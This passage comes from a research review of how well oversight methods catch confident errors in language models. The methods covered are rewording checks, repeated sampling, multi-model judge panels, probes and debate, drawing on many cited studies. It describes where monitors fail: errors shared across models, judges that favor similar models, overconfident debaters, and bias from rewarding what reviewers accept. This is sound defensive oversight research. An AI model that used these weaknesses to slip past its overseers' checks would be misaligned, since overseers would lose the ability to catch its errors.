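| Not right, and the check misses it | 109 of 237 | 190 of 237 |
| Right, but the check flags it | 173 of 763 | 44 of 763 |
| Accuracy of the answers that pass | 84% | 79% |

Each check catches answers whose label changes with the wording. Both miss answers whose label stays the same, and the lenient check also misses those whose label changes in only a minority of versions. The strict check flags 301 answers, of which 128 are not right. A reviewer who picked 301 answers at random would find about 71 that were not right. The strict check is therefore clearly better than chance, but it misses almost half of the answers it should catch, and most of its flags are false alarms.

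These counts are rough for three reasons. In about 96 of the 237 answers, the model did not attempt the question, so these are not errors. Two different wrong answers get the same label, so a check that compared the answers themselves would catch more errors. Finally, the strict column's 30% disagreement rate, which uses the paper's separate rates for right and other answers, is higher than the paper's overall rate of 21% for GPT-4.1 on these questions. The lenient column matches the overall rate.

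The stricter check is not always better. On grade-school math, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the strict check would flag about 240 right ones and catch only 22 of the 60 wrong ones. A reviewer would find one error in every 12 flagged answers, compared with one in every 17 answers picked at random. The lenient check would catch 13 of the wrong answers and flag only about 18 right ones. When errors are rare and each question has many rewordings, a slip on one rewording is weak evidence that the original answer was wrong.

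Rewording can also make a model less cautious. Faghih and colleagues had models reword a factual question and then answer it with their rewordings in view. Six of the seven models gave more right answers, but several also gave many more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Qwen3-8B's right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. An overseer should therefore compare separate answers to the rewordings, because letting the model combine them into one answer removes the disagreement that would have served as a warning.

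### When a consistent model is a poor one

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models six multiple-choice tests with five rewordings of each question (*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*). On average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions. Agreement across wordings is weak evidence that an answer is correct if the model ignores the question.

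Among the larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.79). Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be wrong more often (correlation −0.51). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer because they barely understand the question.

The scores suggest an even simpler explanation for some of them, which is that the models always picked the same option number. Four of the weakest models had identical accuracy on all six tests, as they would if they did this. Their accuracy was between 22% and 27%, about what guessing among four options would give. Such errors would be perfectly stable, but an overseer would notice the problem after reading a handful of answers. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that small models hold fixed false beliefs. It does show that an overseer should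 compare a model's agreement with its accuracy on some known answers before relying on a consistency check.

### Confident errors under rewording

Neither Faghih and colleagues nor Lunardi and colleagues recorded how confident the models were, so their results cannot show whether confident errors survive rewording. The most relevant evidence comes from Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues. They found that putting a question in a new setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project, led models to give certain but wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly when asked directly.

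When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the certain errors were those that changed little when the question was repeated. An overseer could have exposed them by removing the setting and asking the question directly, because the model then answered correctly. However, the researchers had selected questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, and they changed much more than the wording. Their results therefore show that some confident errors persist when a question is repeated but change when it is reworded, without showing how common such errors are. Where a model has never learned the right answer, as with many of the obscure facts that Huang and colleagues asked about, rewording may only produce another mistake. If that mistake differs from the first, the change would still warn a reviewer.

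## Do errors become more stable and more widely shared as models improve?

Repeating a question will expose fewer of a future model's errors if those errors become more stable, and checking with a second model will expose fewer if both models make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured both trends, and the results seem to point in opposite directions. A single model's errors vary more between attempts when the task is long, while different models increasingly make the same errors.

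### How to split error into bias and variance

Statisticians usually estimate variance by training the same kind of model several times. Hägele and colleagues, who introduced the term error-incoherence, instead kept the model fixed and varied the attempt. On multiple-choice questions, they had the most capable models give a probability for every option. They scored each attempt by its cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right option, and split the average score into two parts:

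$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_c y_c \ln f_c\Bigr]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\bigr]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of option $c$ in one attempt, $y_c$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts. The model's typical answer, $\bar f$, is the geometric mean of its probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. (The equation printed in the paper lacks the minus sign.)

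Suppose a question has two options. If half of a model's attempts give the right option a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the bias term is 0.69 and the variance term is 0.51. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total, here about 0.42. If every attempt gives the right option 0.1, all of the error is bias and error-incoherence is 0. It is also 0 if every attempt gives the right option 0.5, even though those probabilities favor neither option. Error-incoherence therefore measures how much a model's probabilities vary between attempts, not how confident they are.

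For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. If a test fails in a share $w$ of the attempts, the error is $w$, the squared bias is $w^2$ and the variance is $w(1-w)$, so the error-incoherence is $1-w$. A test that fails in 3 of 30 attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that fails in 27 of 30 has an error-incoherence of 0.1.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), they made three attempts with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance there comes from the prompt. They also used 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a set of questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini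 and the Qwen3 family.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. For Qwen3, it rose in almost the same way at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have explained why longer reasoning came with more error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, at about the same accuracy. The same was true of coding attempts that took more actions. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

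The results for model size were less uniform. On MMLU, error-incoherence fell as Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, but only on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Bias and variance both shrank with size, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly than bias, so it made up a larger share of a smaller total error. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

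The clearest evidence that larger models are more incoherent comes from a toy experiment. Researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, their consistent error (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistent error (variance), so variance made up a larger share of the error that remained.

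Hägele and colleagues also tested how far averaging helps. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of $E$ answers. Variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, and bias did not change:

$$\text{error}(E) = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

If a model's error is half bias and half variance, averaging ten answers removes 45% of it, and bias makes up 91% of what remains. An overseer who already averages the model's answers or takes a vote among them will therefore mostly see stable errors, even if single answers are quite noisy.

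Hägele and colleagues point out the most important limit on these results. They divide bias into two parts, the gap between a model's average behavior and its training goal, and the gap between the training goal and what the developers wanted. In their tasks, the goal was simply the right answer, so they think the second gap was negligible. Training can shrink variance and the first gap but not the second. If developers reward the wrong thing, such as whatever reviewers accept, the researchers worry that the second gap would come to dominate the errors of very capable models. Those errors would be stable. The method also needs a known right answer, so it provides little evidence about open-ended work or hidden goals.

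### Criticism and newer models

In a 2026 forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the paper's experiments. With Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also argues that the ratio is uninformative by itself, because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever fails, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

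Hägele and colleagues replied twice in the discussion of that post. They first accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. After updating their own blog post, they replied again to defend the paper, arguing that the relationship with model size is complex but the relationship with task length is "extremely robust". In the revised blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The claim that larger models are noisier therefore has little support beyond the hardest questions and the toy experiment.

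*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is associated with noisier errors but questions the explanation. On many questions, longer reasoning can make more of the options look plausible, in which case the effect would come from the questions rather than the models. The explanation matters for predicting how future systems will behave, but less for someone checking an answer today, who can treat unusually long reasoning as a reason to ask again either way. The post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

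All of the paper's models date from summer 2025 or earlier. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) sampled newer models repeatedly on the same questions, though it did not measure error-incoherence. It used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for what a hint means. A model read the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention, four times per game. The table covers players who had received a hint, which was the only evidence available about their convention.

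| Model | Wrong about a player | Three copies all wrong | All wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but a much larger share of its errors were stable. When one sample from Opus 5.5 was wrong, the other three were also wrong 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 5.5 still made fewer stable errors in total, though more than half as many as GPT-5.4-mini. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but neither its accuracy nor the agreement among its errors changed noticeably.

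This task is short and has only two possible answers. The result fits what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions and does not contradict their result for long tasks. Some of the stability also came from how the prompt presented the options. When a player had received no hint, most samples chose convention "A", which came first in the prompt. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the two definitions under their labels, the default mostly stayed with the label. Swapping the labels would expose this kind of error, which repeating the same prompt would never do.

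### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If one model's errors are stable, an overseer can consult another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this is likely to help by counting how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no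 publicly stated connection between the two models.

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. For Helm, they estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their joint errors, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

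Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

In this formula, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models agree if each picks an option at random according to its own token probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two unrelated models that are as accurate as the first two. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

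However, CAPA depends on the models' confidence as well as on their shared errors. If two models always choose the same option on four-option questions and are right half the time, CAPA is 1 when both give their choice a probability of 1. It is only 0.33 when both give their choice 0.7 and divide the rest evenly, although their errors are still identical. Post-training tends to raise token probabilities, so it could raise CAPA without making errors more alike. Goel and colleagues did find a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions. But confidence cannot explain the whole trend, because other similarity measures gave consistent results and Kim and colleagues used only the models' final choices.

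Both studies also assume that unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models with nothing else in common may choose it, and an overseer would still face a shared error. But if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong, so they share no real error. Such questions inflate the measured agreement more as the models make fewer real errors.

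Shared errors also distort grading when one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had models judge free-text answers without seeing the solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and underrate stronger models because they sometimes mark right answers wrong.

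### What correlation does to a panel

A panel of models is useful because separate mistakes tend to cancel out. The average of $n$ independent votes has $1/n$ of the variance of a single vote. If each pair of votes has an error correlation of $\rho$, that fraction becomes $(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. The panel is then only as steady as a smaller number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

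With nine votes and a correlation of $\rho = 0.95$, the effective number of votes is $n_{\text{eff}} = 9/(1 + 8 \times 0.95)$, or about one. Adding votes helps less and less, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$.

A correlation of 0.95 is realistic when all the votes come from one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges pick the better response in each of 419 pairs, and sampled each judge repeatedly. Qwen3 judges had error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. Whether a vote was wrong therefore depended almost entirely on the pair being judged, so nearly all of these judges' errors were stable. Extra votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only slightly, from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five.

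Panels of different models do better, but by less than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine frontier models from seven families on questions about how one sentence relates to another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. The first two rows of the table apply the formula to the correlations that Yang and colleagues measured.

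| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes from one Qwen3 judge | 0.94–0.97 | 1.03–1.05 |
| Nine votes from one MiniMax judge | 0.66–0.71 | 1.35–1.43 |
| Nine frontier models from seven families | about 0.38 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Better judges do not always make more stable errors. The MiniMax judges were less biased than the smallest Qwen3 judge, but their errors were less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

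A panel worth two or three votes may or may not beat its best member. In Kohli's tests, the panel beat the best single judge by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every individual judge. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that majority votes among three small models added only 0.06% once accuracy was near 89%.

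The number of effective votes also doesn't fully predict a panel's accuracy. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), researchers replaced one of seven judges with a separate verification signal. The panel became more accurate, but its number of effective votes did not detectably change. One better vote can decide a close case without making the panel noticeably more independent.

If every model on a panel fails the same 3% of questions, neither voting nor any other way of choosing among their answers can be right more than 97% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured such failures across 67 models and reports that the average correlation between pairs of models underestimates how often all of them fail together. The underestimate grows with the number of models. All the models failed together on only a few questions, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

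### Looking inside the models or mixing families

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different reasons, so their internal signals could reveal an error that their outputs do not. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests this on 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, each of which judged whether claims were true. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether a claim is true.

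They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept. If the two accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{false agreement} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When the researchers set outputs and probes to accept the same share of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for one type of probe. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Reading the activations did not make the two checks more independent, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors (0.28 against 0.25). With a second type of probe, the difference in correlation was larger and statistically clear.

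Choosing models from different families helped little. With the first type of probe, it reduced error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type, false agreement was slightly higher between models from different families. The formula explains this, because false agreement also depends on how often each checker accepts false claims. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 4.2% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. But if the less correlated partner accepts 15% instead of 10%, both accept 4.3%, which cancels the gain from diversity.

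Mixing models can help more when the alternative is several copies of one model. In the Hanabi experiment, teams that mixed four Claude models were less accurate on average than copies of Opus 5.5, but three members were all wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the copies. The Opus copies were so alike that replacing one with almost any other model added some independence.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without known answers. They gave the models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. On three of the four datasets with such pairs, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this test alone proved that at least 2–11% were. The test misses cases where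 both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

Shared errors were not always confident. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. For one type of probe, this ranking separated shared errors from true claims with an AUROC of 0.77 (0.5 is chance). On unfamiliar datasets, the AUROC of their detection methods fell to about 0.65. A confidence gate that used the probes could catch some shared errors, but it would need checking on each new kind of task.

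### When shared errors help

Correlated errors are bad for a panel because its members are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. In other arrangements they can be an advantage. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate this with two judgments, each of which is wrong 20% of the time:

| | Errors independent | Errors fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| The task fails only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |
| The task fails if either is wrong | 36% | 20% |

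The first row describes two reviewers, either of whom can stop a bad output. The second row describes a chain of agents in which every step has to be right. When the agents share errors, those errors fall in fewer runs, so more runs of the chain succeed.

Hanabi is mostly of the first kind, because one player who reads a teammate correctly can make up for the others' mistakes. In games where the team could tolerate at least one fatal mistake, the researchers made all players share the same mistaken beliefs, at unchanged accuracy, and the team lost 17–35% of the benefit it could have gained from knowing the conventions. They had predicted that shared errors would help in games with no such margin, but the two effects canceled out.

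People share errors too. Beaumaster and Schrater reanalyzed data on people who labeled images, judged emotions in video clips or forecast world events. Three people were all wrong 2.7 to 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The same correlation helped groups that needed all three members to be right, which succeeded up to 14 percentage points more often than independence predicts. Replacing a panel of models with a panel of people would therefore not make the votes independent, although people may well make different mistakes than models do.

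### How errors can be noisier and more widely shared

The two trends are compatible because error-incoherence compares attempts by one model, while error correlation compares different models. The same tasks can be hard for two models even if each model fails on them only some of the time.

Errors can become less stable and more widely shared at the same time. Suppose two older models attempt the same ten tasks. Each always fails on one task, a different one for each model, and always succeeds on the rest. Both have an error rate of 10%, and their errors are all stable and never shared. Two newer models always succeed on eight of the tasks and each fail half the time on the same remaining two. Their error rate is also 10%, but their error-incoherence, on the measure used for coding tests, is 0.5, compared with 0 for the older pair. Both newer models fail on the same task 5% of the time, whereas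 independent errors would coincide 1% of the time. The error correlation has risen from −0.11 to 0.44.

Noise limits how often two models' errors can coincide. When a model fails a pass-or-fail task, the chance that it fails again on a second attempt is 1 minus error-incoherence, with each task weighted by how often the model fails it. Another model with the same error rate and error-incoherence cannot fail where the first model failed more often than that. If error-incoherence is 0.5, each model will get at least half of the other's failed attempts right. Older models could be far below this limit because they failed on different tasks. Newer models can move closer to it even while longer tasks lower the limit.

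The evidence for the two trends also comes largely from different kinds of tasks. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, where there are only a few ways to be wrong. The rise in variance is clearest in long reasoning and long series of actions. Two coding agents may fail on the same task with quite different faulty programs, which is not a shared error by the definition used here. Comparing the programs would give a reviewer a warning that comparing two multiple-choice answers would not.

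On long tasks, comparing single attempts by two models can still expose many errors, though fewer than their separate error rates suggest. Taking a majority vote within each model first can make the comparison less useful. Suppose each attempt by either model has an independent 60% chance of failing on a hard task, and every failure produces the same wrong result. If each model makes one attempt, both will be wrong 36% of the time. If each takes a majority vote over nine attempts, both will be wrong 54% of the time. An overseer who keeps the individual attempts will still see the disagreement that the vote removes.

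## Does debate expose confident errors?

Asking a model again, or asking a second model, exposes an error only if the answers differ. Debate adds an opponent who is rewarded for finding what is wrong with an answer. That incentive is the same whether the answer had a token probability of 0.99 or 0.4, and whether the model gives it once or every time it is asked. If a debater claimed that Saskatoon is the capital of Saskatchewan, the opponent could point out that the provincial legislature is in Regina. A judge who knew nothing about Canada could then check that one fact.

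Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results. Debate usually helped judges when only the debaters could see and quote the text, but it helped less consistently when judges and debaters had the same information.

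Debate can fail to expose an error in three ways:

- Both debaters hold the same false belief, so neither raises the objection.
- The judge holds a stable false belief and rejects the right objection.
- The judge responds to manner, such as length or technical language, and not to substance.

### When the debaters share the error

If the rules assign one answer to each debater, one debater has to defend the right answer even when both models would choose the wrong one on their own. This works only if the right answer is one of the two assigned. In another format, a proposer writes its own answer and a critic decides whether to agree. A critic that makes the same mistake as the proposer will endorse the wrong answer, so the judge hears two models support it.

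In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the proposer-critic format on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The same model played proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the proposed answer was right. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones. They also estimated how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

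| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked the answer: consultancy | Judge checked the answer: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
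| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right answers barely changed. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit on the programming problems, so the gain did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

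The critic could help even though the same model had made the error. The debating models solved 60–74% of the problems but scored 76–91% when they checked a finished answer. Checking is a different task from answering again, so it can expose some stable errors that repetition would miss. But debate helped only when the critic was also better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them.

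Where debate helped, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's. The critic's blind spots therefore carried over to the judge, and most of the judge's mistakes came from endorsing wrong answers. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the same experiments, recommends measuring the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before relying on debate for a new kind of task. The two conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

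The debaters' own confidence is unlikely to help the judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models and privately asked each debater after every speech how likely it was to win. Two calibrated debaters' estimates would average about 50%, but the actual average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance.

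Some of that confidence could reflect a belief that the other model was weaker, but the pattern persisted when models debated identical copies of themselves. Even when the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average stated confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The models were rating their chance of winning an argument, not whether a fact was true, and they date from 2025 or earlier. Still, judges have reason to ignore a debater's assurances that its case is strong.

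### When the judge is consistently wrong

A debater who finds the flaw still needs a judge who recognizes it. In a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute, Irving and Hilton considered how debate might cope with a judge who makes systematic errors.

The human judge is modeled as a function $H$ that takes a question and returns a distribution over answers, since people do not always answer the same way. An idealized procedure $M$ answers a large question by breaking it into a tree of smaller ones and asking the judge the smallest ones. Running $M$ in full would take too many steps, so debate is used to skip most of them.

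$M$ can handle a judge's random errors the way an overseer handles a model's, by repeating the question several times and taking the majority answer. If the judge always gets a question wrong, $M$ has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

Nobody knows in advance which questions to avoid. Irving and Hilton therefore assume only that the errors are not too common. If questions come from a distribution $\mu$, the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them:

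$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\bigl[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

They then add a rule to the debate. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Before they start, Bob chooses a classifier $R$ that marks certain questions, and whenever one of these comes up he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. He may mark no more than the same fraction of questions:

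$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\bigl[R(x) = 1\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

If Alice's case relies on the judge's mistakes, Bob can correct them all, but he can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would hold no matter which $\varepsilon$-fraction of the judge's answers were wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that a program never leaks passwords. There are 1,000 equally likely questions about the program, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's argument depends on a single answer, Bob overwrites it and wins, even if her claim is true. If she has 21 checks, each based on a different question, and needs most of them to succeed, Bob can spoil only ten, and she wins with the other eleven. With 19 checks, she would lose because Bob could spoil a majority.

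If the claim is false and a perfect judge would mark all 21 checks as failed, the real judge's errors could let at most ten pass, so Alice would lose. The rule therefore protects against false claims, but Alice needs a lot of separate evidence to win when her claim is true.

The protection depends on the choice of $\mu$, which Irving and Hilton leave unresolved. Suppose that questions about an obscure encryption routine make up 0.5% of the software questions people normally answer, but trained debaters steer almost every dispute towards them. If $\mu$ is the normal mix of questions, a judge could be wrong about that routine every time and still satisfy the assumption. Bob could also overwrite every answer about it, so that Alice could not win even with a true claim.

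If $\mu$ is instead the mix of questions that come up in debates, Bob can overwrite only 1% of those. But this requires the judge to be right on 99% of a very unusual set of questions, and doing well on ordinary questions is weak evidence of that. The debaters' behavior shows which questions come up, but not how often the judge answers them correctly.

A classifier that covers every possible question would also be too large to write down, so Irving and Hilton suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. For each question, the software runs Cliff to decide whether to reject the judge's answer, then resets it so that its choices stay consistent. Testing Cliff on random questions from $\mu$ shows whether it rejects too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance.

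A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ on questions without known answers. One reply suggested comparing the judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. The other option was to raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stops making progress and then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the method can tolerate, not how often the judge is wrong.

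Alice's 21 checks also help less if they share a weakness. If one false belief about password storage made the judge wrong on 15 of them, the 1% assumption would fail and Bob could not correct them all. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* discusses a similar problem in prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol that breaks a claim into subclaims. The protocol's guarantee relies on independent evidence for each subclaim, and its designers acknowledge that it cannot verify that independence.

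### Human judges with false beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge's false beliefs. Their five experiments involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological topics. Participants first said whether they believed a general claim, such as that people had developed supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

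One group then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the specific statements. Another group questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which could be the false one. Afterward, both groups answered again. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
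| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average stated confidence | Rose from 58 to 68 | Rose from 57 to 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. Consultancy, in which people heard from one persuasive model, changed more people's answers and raised confidence more than debate did, but it slightly reduced accuracy.

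Debate's advantage is less certain than it appears from the accuracy figures. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, and with 92 people, its final accuracy of 57.6% could still be the result of guessing. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups could also be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that debate changed almost five times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

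Of the 45 people in the debate group who began with the false general belief, nine chose the right specific statement before the debate and 20 did so afterwards. Debate therefore helped some people overcome a false belief, but more than half still got the question wrong. People who began with lower confidence gained about four percentage points more than those with higher confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

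Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. After the debate on US flight policy, for instance, the question could be about a supersonic aircraft accident in 2000. The participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, so the experiment did not show that correcting one false claim also corrects related ones.

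Discussion among judges did not help either. In one experiment, people read a debate, gave their answers and then discussed it in small groups. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An overseer who took the higher confidence as a sign of better judgment would be mistaken.

### AI judges with false beliefs

Debate gave mixed results when Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Many of the AI judges already knew the relevant facts, so they had less to learn from debate than people did.

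The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate tended to strengthen whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, though neither change was statistically significant. With a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are only a rough guide to how models handle their own mistakes, because the researchers asked the judges both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

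AI judges can also be too easily swayed. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that they often reverse their verdicts when challenged, and that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how stable its verdicts are. A good debate judge changes its verdict for sound objections but not unsound ones, so counting reversals alone does not show how well it judges.

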